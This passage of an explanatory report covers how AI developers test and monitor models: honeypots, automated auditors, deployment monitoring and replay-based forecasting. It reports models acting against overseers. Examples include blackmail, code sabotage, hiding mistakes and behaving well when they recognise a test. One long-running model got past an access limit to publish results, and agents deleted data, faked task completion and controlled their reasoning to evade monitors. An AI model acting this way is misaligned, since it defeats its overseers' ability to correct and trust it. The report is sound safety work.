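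The results also change how to interpret an earlier success. Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 runs of its honeypot scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues disclosed that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on similar honeypots. In situations very different from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

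This is a broader problem than contamination. The test resembled the training even if they had no questions in common, as with OpenAI's broken browsing tool. A developer therefore has to keep whole kinds of situation out of training, as well as individual test questions. If it trains a model on stories about an office assistant that discovers an affair in the company's email, it could test the model on scenarios about a laboratory assistant that can hide a failed experiment and a chatbot whose user gradually talks it into helping with fraud.

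Testing models in new situations does reveal new faults. A year after the blackmail results, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

### Simulated users

Writing new situations by hand is slow, and a fixed prompt cannot adapt to what the model does. So developers increasingly use one model to test another, in a conversation that neither the developers nor the tested model can fully predict.

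In the simplest version, one model plays a user. The tester gives it a goal, some facts and rules for when to reveal them, then lets it talk to the candidate model for many turns. A grader scores the whole conversation. To test for sycophancy, for instance, the simulated user might describe a business plan, defend it against criticism and announce on the tenth turn that they have quit their job. This can reveal a model that criticises the plan honestly at first but gives in under pressure, a failure that a single question would miss.

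The simulated user can make the task easier by revealing a fact too early, or impossible by inventing one. *RealCLI* (2026), a test of coding assistants, reduces the risk of these mistakes by setting a condition for revealing each piece of information. A separate judge then checks whether the user kept to the script. In 98% of the conversations it audited, the judge found no deviation that affected the result.

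Simulated users can also be too easy to please. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a complete YouTube channel package, including a logo and a banner. The image tool fails. One assistant delivers the files and the other delivers only prompts for making them, but the simulated user is about equally positive about both. A grader that relied on the user's satisfaction would score both assistants well, so it should check separately whether the files exist.

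### Automated auditors

An automated auditor has more freedom because it invents the situation as well as the user. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic published in October 2025. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows.

1. A researcher writes a short seed instruction, such as "see whether the model hides a mistake from its employer".
2. The auditor, itself a language model, invents a setting with a system prompt, messages and imitation tools.
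3. The candidate model responds, and the auditor decides what to try next. It can also go back to an earlier point and take the conversation in another direction.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for faults such as deception or sycophancy.
5. Researchers read the most interesting transcripts and revise the seed instructions.

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a similar internal tool and about 400 seed instructions, and its researchers spent dozens of hours reading the results. Anthropic has since used Petri on every new Claude model. In May 2026 it handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

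*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one fault in depth, whereas Petri searches widely for faults. A researcher describes a behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios and estimates how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. A developer could use Petri to discover that a model sometimes hides its mistakes, and Bloom to compare how often two versions do so. As with Dynabench, these rates do not predict how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

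The judge is a weak point in both, because many of the faults are matters of opinion and a judge from the same family as the candidate model may share its blind spots. For one comparison between companies, Anthropic therefore averaged the results of four auditors and five judges from three developers. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's scores correlated strongly with human labels and that Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from ones they had deliberately made to misbehave. A developer should repeat both checks for every new behaviour, since a judge that recognises flattery may still miss sabotage in code.

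Auditors also write unrealistic scenarios, which models may recognise as tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had another model reject messages that looked artificial. This reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misbehaviour by about 5%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Audits then looked more realistic than real coding sessions in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, where 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable. The rate of cheating did not change significantly. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the material an auditor is given can affect how often it elicits a fault, so a developer comparing two models should give the auditor the same material for both.

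Another solution is to start from a real session and let the auditor continue it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) found that such audits looked as realistic as the sessions they came from. In 900 of them, no model stated outright that it was in a test. Real conversations can also be replayed, and Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replays as in production traffic.

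### Held-out attackers and late tests

Auditors and human attackers are no longer held out once developers train on what they find. A developer can therefore divide its attackers into two groups before training starts. The first group attacks early versions, and the developer trains the model on every attack that works. The second group uses different methods and sees the model only when it is a release candidate. If the first group then succeeds in 1% of its attempts against the release candidate and the second in 15%, the model has learned to resist particular attacks but remains vulnerable to new ones. A developer that measured only the first group's success rate would miss this.

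The grader for such a test may count a reply as harmful because it sounds sinister, even though the instructions would not work, or pass a reply that opens with a refusal and then answers the question. An expert should therefore check a sample of the replies it flagged and a sample of those it passed. If the developer retrains the model to fix what the second group found, it will need a third group to test the result.

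Developers can also write behavioural tests after training has ended, much as LiveCodeBench uses problems newer than the training data. The two models that Kutasov and colleagues mostly used had finished their first stage of training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, but later models may have read about it. According to research cited by Donnelly and colleagues, a model that has learned how evaluations work may score as safer even if it never mentions a test. A model may still notice that a late test is artificial, and writing the test late leaves little time to check the grader. Bloom can speed up the writing, but a person still has to read enough transcripts to know whether the scores are meaningful.

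### Void or merely weaker

Developers disagree about what to do with a good result when the model may have recognised the test, and Anthropic has taken both positions. It declined to publish full honeypot results for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that Willison quotes, it explained that the model had often mentioned being tested, and that the suite contained many variants of only three core scenarios. Anthropic expected that the model had recognised the other variants without saying so, and did not trust the results to show how it would behave in real extreme situations.

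Anthropic argued that its evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still valid. Most of the scenarios that the model remarked might be tests would also have seemed suspicious to a human reader, and it made no such remarks about many subtler ones. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar argument in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a review of the system card. He wrote that the model had also improved on some tests that presented situations it could easily meet in real use and contained no signs that they were tests.

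Both positions can be right, depending on how many of the scenarios the model recognises. Suppose, as the worst case, that it always behaves well when it recognises a test. Then

rate when unaware = observed rate / (1 − share of tests recognised).

If a model misbehaves in 2% of scenarios, recognises 13% of them as tests and behaves well in those, its misbehaviour rate when unaware is about 2.3%, a difference that would rarely change a decision. If it recognises 80%, the rate when unaware is 10%. If it recognises them all, the observed rate will be zero however badly it would behave elsewhere, so the result is void.

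A perfect score needs the same correction. With no failures in 100 scenarios, a developer can normally be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3%. If the model recognised 80 of them as tests, only 20 count, and the upper limit rises to about 14%. Even this is optimistic, because the developer knows only about recognition that appears in the model's output, and the scenarios the model did not recognise may be the ones that gave it the least incentive to misbehave.

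Bad results can also be less reliable when a model recognises a test. Anthropic wondered whether earlier models had recognised that its scenarios were fictional and merely played along. But a developer that dismissed every failure for that reason would learn nothing from its tests, and a model that plays along with a story about sabotage may act the same way in a real situation that resembles the story.

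Anthropic's best evidence about Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour came from monitoring its use outside tests. Staff had used early versions for ordinary programming, and a monitor that checked about 10% of the model's actions found no more concerning behaviour than with previous models. This work gave the model few signs of a test but also few chances to commit blackmail, so it could not replace the honeypots.

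## 2024 to July 2026: monitoring models in use

Real use gives a model few signs that it is being tested, but it produces far more text than people can read. Developers use software to scan the text and pass a small share to human reviewers. They first used this monitoring to find abusive customers, but between 2024 and 2026 they also began using it to gather evidence about the models themselves, including models that only their staff could use.

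### From traffic to action

A developer first chooses which traffic to record and how much of it to check. The best monitors are large language models, and running one on everything is expensive. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain that developers often run cheap monitors on most traffic and keep the strong ones for riskier activity. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates at which Anthropic checked its own staff's traffic. One monitor checked all outputs with extended reasoning from common agent programs. A stronger one, which also read the prompts, checked 25% of the consequential actions of common coding agents, 0.2% of other tool use and about 0.02% of the rest.

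A small random sample is enough to detect common faults, but activity in which one action could do great damage needs full coverage. Suppose agents complete a million tasks a week and misreport their results in one task in 1,000. A 0.2% sample will contain 2,000 tasks, including about two of the 1,000 misreported ones, so it will usually reveal the fault. But a single disastrous action has only a one in 500 chance of being in the sample.

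Next, to protect privacy, software can strip out names and other personal details, and the developer can limit who may open the original text. A grader then compares each conversation or task with a written definition of misbehaviour. If that definition is vague, all the earlier work can be wasted. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, and the program's developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each group. They drew opposite conclusions because they defined fairness differently.

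Finally, people review some of the flagged cases and may close an account, correct a filter, write a new test or roll back the model. Many monitors run offline, on records of finished work, so the harm may already have happened when a reviewer opens the case. A live monitor can stop the model in time, but each false alarm interrupts somebody's work.

### Clio and faults nobody had listed

A grader with a list of faults will miss any that are not on the list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic searched for uses of Claude that nobody had thought to look for. A language model summarises each conversation in a phrase that leaves out private details, such as "asks for search keywords about roof repair". Software turns each phrase into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups phrases with similar numbers. A model then names each group and sorts thousands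 of groups under a few dozen headings for analysts to browse.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

For general research, Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a model deletes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, the team found no private information in the groups that remained. This does not guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might extract private information from such a system. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check so that a few authorised employees can trace a suspicious group back to its accounts.

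One such group contained requests from many accounts for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It also ran Clio after this release because it knew its testers could not have anticipated every risk.

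Anthropic also used Clio to find errors in its other monitors. It had a model score how worrying each conversation was, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the existing safety filters had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the filters had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they had often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation.

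Clio forms a group only when it finds many similar conversations, so it will miss a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. People have to check the leads Clio produces, and Anthropic does not penalise accounts based on a group alone.

*Hodoscope* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. It compares the actions of different groups of agents and shows a reviewer which actions are unusually common in one group. The comparison exposed a flaw in Commit0, a coding benchmark, where agents could recover the correct code from the project's saved history. The flaw had inflated the scores of five models.

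### Counting known misbehaviour

Once a developer knows which fault to look for, it can count how often the fault occurs and rate how serious each case is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes a monitor that does this for coding agents inside the company. The monitor reads the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and assigns each case a category and a severity from 0 to 4. The main faults are getting around restrictions, careless destruction and false reports of success.

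Most cases are minor, such as an agent sounding more confident than it should. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or uploading sensitive files to an unapproved service. In one case, a user told the agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). The agent could not find them, so it deleted work on three others and later admitted that some of that work might be lost. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan, which OpenAI had seen only in artificial cases it had made to check the monitor.

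The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it replayed staff tasks with both models and when it monitored live staff use. It called the absolute rates low. The highest rate in OpenAI's chart was about a quarter of a percent of tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. That is about 250 cases per 100,000 tasks, which a company that lets agents work unsupervised might not consider low.

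A total that ignored severity would have hidden most of this, because exaggerated claims of success far outnumber deleted files. But OpenAI cautioned that its staff use the models differently from customers, so the figures are better evidence of risk inside the company than outside it. OpenAI has since begun to deploy misalignment monitoring more broadly, according to its description of GPT-6 Astra, a later model.

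### Why two flags in three can be wrong

When the behavior a monitor is meant to detect is rare, most of its alarms will be false, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text. Suppose agents misbehave in 0.06% of tasks, and the monitor catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tasks. The expected numbers in a million tasks are as follows.

| | Misbehaviour | Sound work | All tasks |
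|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 540 | 999 | 1,539 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 998,401 | 998,461 |
| Total | 600 | 999,400 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flags that are right is

540 / (540 + 999) = 35%.

If the misbehaviour were ten times rarer, only about 5% of the flags would be right, even though the monitor would be just as good. At the original rate, adding a second check that keeps 95% of the real cases and dismisses 90% of the false ones would leave 513 real cases and about 100 false ones, so 84% of the remaining flags would be right. However, the two checks together would miss 87 of the 600 real cases, compared with 60 for the first check alone.

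The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the number of faults. Here it is more than two and a half times too high. A developer that knows its monitor's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.154% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.06%.

But the corrected estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the developer believes that this rate is 0.12% when it is really 0.1%, its estimate will be 0.038%, which understates the problem by more than a third.

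People can measure false alarms by reading a random sample of flags, but misses are harder to measure. In this example only one unflagged task in about 16,600 contains misbehaviour, so a person who read 1,000 of them would probably find none. Developers therefore test the monitor on cases they already know are bad. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with the monitor it uses during training, which reliably detected about 90% of known ways to cheat. Such a test cannot show how many unfamiliar faults the monitor would catch.

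The assumed figures produce about 1.5 flags per 1,000 tasks, close to Anthropic's rate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 after software filters and summarises the rest. Anthropic has said that it has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review, so nobody knows how many serious cases never reach the reviewers. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes a more cautious way to save reviewers' time. Its method ranks the flags most likely to be false so that people can check them, but does not cancel any.

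### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what monitoring revealed about an unreleased model. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry that spring. It had gone through the company's usual tests, and a limited group of staff had begun to use it.

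Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and reported back to the user. The new model often kept looking for another way. Once, despite instructions to share a result only inside the company, it got past a limit on outside access and published the result on a public site. Another time, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. The tests had missed this behaviour because OpenAI had designed them for shorter tasks, in which a model has less time to try alternatives.

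The existing safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. But over a long task, a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. Reading a file, copying part of it and sending a message are each routine for an assistant, but together they can amount to a leak.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved better in real use. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole task. The monitor can pause the task and alert the user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

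The team then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. It restored access for a limited group. When the account appeared several weeks later, the company had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way.

The replays are good evidence that OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew about. They are weaker evidence about new faults, because the team had designed the safeguards with the same incidents in mind and OpenAI published no counts. A developer can avoid the first problem by keeping some incidents out of the design work and using them only for the final check. Replays are also inexact, since a model may act differently the second time and engineers cannot exactly recreate its environment.

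Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised the company for pausing the model and publishing the details, but objected that it had mostly improved its detection of the behaviour. The model still seemed prone to put its task ahead of its instructions, and a more capable successor with the same tendency might act on it in ways the monitor does not cover. He also doubted that the low-severity cases were reassuring. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out.

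OpenAI tried to change the model as well as contain it, and training it to remember instructions apparently helped. Comparing the number of unwanted attempts per task before and after the changes, including attempts the monitor stopped, would settle the disagreement. If attempts had fallen from one task in 100 to one in 10,000, the model itself would have improved, but if they had stayed at one in 100, its good record would depend on the monitor.

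### What monitoring misses

A monitor can check only the traffic that a developer records, and the gaps are sometimes large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting disabled Anthropic's biological safety filters for about 50,000 outside contractors, as well as the log of what those filters would have caught. The fault lasted eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic then searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

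The commentary on Anthropic's risk report describes a smaller gap with a more visible result. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task, and one of the helper agents it started deleted many other jobs on a shared computing system. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

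A high coverage figure can mislead. OpenAI reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic. But Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning on the cybersecurity tests during which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators who later reviewed the incident estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for the activities that could do the most harm.

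Monitoring misses some traffic because certain business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. Anthropic left these customers out of Clio. It now plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because an attack can consist of many requests that each look harmless. Customers with confidential data have good reasons to object, so any policy must compromise between monitoring and confidentiality. Developers cannot monitor models that users download and run themselves.

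Searching old records can be slow and expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases where its models had reached the open internet. The first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and Anthropic did not discover one January incident until August. The search came too late to prevent the incidents it found, and a smaller developer could hardly afford one like it.

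Monitoring also depends heavily on reasoning that a person or another model can read. Charnock and colleagues cite research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which access to an agent's reasoning raised the average share of misbehaviour caught from 52% to 80%. This advantage would shrink if models learned to control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI tests for this by, for example, telling a model to avoid certain words in its reasoning or to use only lowercase letters. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in only 1.3% of reasoning passages about 5,000 tokens long, but that was up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

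A developer can accidentally train a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. This can happen when rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning, as Anthropic disclosed they had in 8% of one set of training episodes because of a technical error. Reasoning may also be honest and still not show what the model did wrong. On some impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol planned to be open about its difficulties, then presented unchecked work as finished in its reply. To catch this, a monitor has to compare the reasoning with the actions and the final answer.

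### Staff use as a test and as a release

OpenAI concluded from the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should add a stage of limited, monitored use before they widen access. Staff are a sensible first group because they can describe faults precisely, and the company can record the systems they work on and cut off their access at once. They also give the model long, untidy tasks that a test writer would not have invented. In this case, before any customer had the model, the stage exposed faults that earlier tests had missed.

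A developer's internal use of a model is arguably already a deployment, and in some ways a riskier one than a public launch. Charnock and colleagues note that agents inside a developer may work under fewer restrictions than customers' agents, and may be able to reach model weights, safety tests and the systems that train later models. METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents in use there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

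Internal use of models can be extensive. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. But these agents mostly write code and run experiments, so a month of such use would reveal little about how a model treats a lonely teenager or a patient who asks about a drug.

There is still a case for a staff stage despite this objection, because without one the public would find the same faults. But giving a model to staff is itself a release decision. The developer should test the model for dangerous abilities beforehand and give the first agents only the access their tasks require. It should also use live monitoring for irreversible actions, since an offline monitor would have recorded the deletion of jobs at Anthropic but not prevented it.

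In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents. It also reported that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a new monitor for them, and that it planned to keep some paused until people had reviewed them manually.

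## December 2025 to July 2026: forecasting misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

Monitoring counts a model's faults only after people have encountered them, but the monitored conversations can also be used to test the next model. Researchers at OpenAI published a first account of this idea in December 2025. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues followed with a study of how well forecasts from deployment simulation matched what happened after release.

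### How a replay works

Suppose in January 2026 someone asked GPT-5.2 to compare two savings accounts, then asked what £3,000 would earn at the better rate. To preview GPT-5.4, the developer keeps the conversation up to and including the second question, deletes GPT-5.2's reply to it, and has GPT-5.4 reply instead. The user never sees the new reply. In the five steps below, Y is the model already in use and X is the candidate.

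1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message.
2. X writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for every category, and counts. The share of replies flagged for category c, written r_c(X → Y), is the forecast.
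5. If the developer releases X, it runs the same graders on X's production traffic. This gives the realised rate, r_c(X), to compare with the forecast.

The arrow points from the model that writes the reply to the model whose conversations it continues, so 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations. In the last step, the developer checks whether the list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how accurate the forecast was.

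The candidate model writes only one reply in each replay, so all the earlier replies in the conversation come from the older model. If a candidate would have flattered a user from the first message, the replay shows only how it continues a conversation that a less flattering model began. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

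### Measuring the error of a forecast

Most of these faults are rare, and a sample may contain no cases of one at all. A forecast of exactly zero causes trouble because nobody can divide by it, and because zero cases in a sample does not mean that the fault never happens. Williams and colleagues therefore smooth each rate slightly. If the grader flags K replies out of N, then

smoothed rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1).

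With no cases in 200,000 replies, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000. With 200 cases the smoothing makes almost no difference.

They then express the error as a factor, the larger of forecast / realised and realised / forecast. A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and forecasting half the true rate is as bad as forecasting double. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, so the error was

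35.2 / 1.7 ≈ 21.

Subtracting the rates would give a very different impression. The two rates are only 0.03 percentage points apart, but in a product that sends ten million replies a day, the forecast implies 170 cases a day and the realised rate implies 3,520. For invented facts, the forecast was 127 per 100,000 replies and the realised rate was 322. That gap is almost six times as wide, but the forecast was off by only a factor of 2.5.

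The miss on calculator hacking was too large to be due to chance. If the team replayed all of its roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a smoothed rate of 1.7 corresponds to about three cases. At the realised rate, the team would have expected about 70.

### Four releases and twenty categories

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI staff, outside software built on the models, and any conversation with an attached file.

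Graders built on GPT-5 checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment, helping with violent crime, or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, which makes them weaker evidence, because a team that already knows the outcomes can adjust its method to match. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests. It filed a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and filed a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the second set was blind even though the model was already in use.

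### Against a forecast of no change

The team compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. The other used OpenAI's existing safety test of difficult conversations, which Williams and colleagues call Challenging Prompts. For each category, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' scores on this test to their actual rates of misbehaviour, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its score.

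To score a forecast p, they measured how surprising it made the outcome:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

Lower scores are better. On calculator hacking, the simulation scored 0.00388 and the assumption of no change (11 cases per 100,000) scored 0.00332, so the assumption did better. The team averaged the differences in score over the categories. It then calculated the probability that the simulation would come out at least this far ahead if, in each category, either forecast had been equally likely to win by the observed margin. This is the p-value in the table, and a small value favours the simulation.

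| Forecasts | Simulation against "no change" | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed 20 April, after improvements | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After later corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The first hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, failed at every stage. The second, that it would beat Challenging Prompts, did better, but correcting two mistakes weakened it. One mistake had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts look worse than they were. The team had also recorded GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. Williams and colleagues say that the final result of 0.047 does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

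A few categories decided the first comparison. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
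| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, and it predicted the threefold rise in false claims about tools almost exactly. But it predicted that invented facts would halve, when they increased. Without that category, it would have been ahead on average. The scoring rule gives common faults the most weight, so an error of the same factor on extremist content, which is about 70 times rarer, hardly affects the result.

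The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4's traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate above about 3 in 100,000, or about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. An audit of the production traffic found none, which fits the hypothesis. But the calculation assumes that the audit always detects a fault that appears at least ten times. So far this has been tested only on calculator hacking, which the audit of the simulated GPT-5.1 release did detect, but that fault was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it.

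### When the rates really move

Assuming that rates will not change is hard to improve on because they often change little. Nine of GPT-5.4's 20 rates were within a factor of 1.5 of GPT-5.2's, and the simulation was closer than this assumption for only three of them. It was closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed more. A developer cannot use this distinction in advance because it does not know which rates will change. But assuming no change can never give a developer what it most needs before a release, which is a warning that a rate will rise.

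For that purpose, the direction of a change matters more than the exact rate. Across the three transitions between successive models, 13 rates in the categories that Challenging Prompts also covers changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%). Across all categories, including those Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

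Three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model involved had a perfect score, so the test could not predict anything. Without those three, the simulation is correct in nine of the ten remaining cases and the older test in seven. The simulation's advantage is then much smaller, although it is a real weakness for a test if every model passes it, and replayed traffic does not have this problem.

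OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the 60 forecasts for the three later models, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. These large errors limit how a developer can use an alarming forecast. If the simulation predicts that a fault will become five times more common, the predicted increase may reflect a change in the model or an error in the simulation.

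### Where the large errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because GPT-5.4's users asked for different things than GPT-5.2's users had, or because the replay did not reproduce the conditions of the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by also using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.4 against GPT-5.4 in production | Only the environment |
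| 5.4 → 5.2 against 5.4 → 5.4 | Only the conversations |
| 5.4 → 5.2 against GPT-5.4 in production | Both, as in a real forecast |

Differences between the test environment and the production environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking had a total error of a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight (21 / 2.5). The team suspects the main problem was that it ran the model with different software than the real product uses, and it has since fixed this. That would make sense for calculator hacking, which involves misusing a browser tool, since small differences in how the tool works could affect whether the model misuses it.

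This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will want. But the two errors can cancel out, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the replay was realistic. A developer needs the same-model replay to check its realism.

The age of the conversations also matters. Some rates varied a great deal from week to week under the same model, and the median variation within a release was larger than the median difference between consecutive releases. OpenAI also changed the system prompt and other settings during those weeks, so users were not the only cause. Williams and colleagues had sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of conversation, but concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better.

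### Forecasts in the system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described a pilot of the method, used mainly to check for serious deterioration. The pilot predicted about 47 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies (99.9534% compliance), and the actual rate was 63 per 100,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, still described the method as experimental and warned of significant biases in some estimates.

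OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because, by the time it released GPT-5.6 in July, it had changed the simulation so much that the old forecasts and the new measurements were no longer comparable. For example, the harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the new simulation found no significant difference between the two models in that category. Most of the fall therefore probably came from the change in measurement. OpenAI said it would prioritise being able to check its forecasts in future system cards. Running the old simulation alongside the new one for a single release would be enough to allow this.

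For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI mostly compared two simulations, 5.6 Sol → 5.5 and 5.5 → 5.5, so that any bias they shared would cancel out. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, that harmful replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and that false claims of finished work would fall by about 30%. These changes passed a statistical test that wrongly flags one in ten unchanged categories, so with about 20 categories, chance alone would produce about two such findings.

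The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. OpenAI may have trained this behaviour out of its models, or the simulation may have missed it. The same method had predicted only 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. Even the same-model replay for GPT-5.5 had a median error of a factor of 1.5 on misaligned behaviour and 1.2 on disallowed content, and several errors were too large to be explained by chance. Only a count of cases in production traffic can show whether the behaviour is gone.

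### Replays that models rarely take for tests

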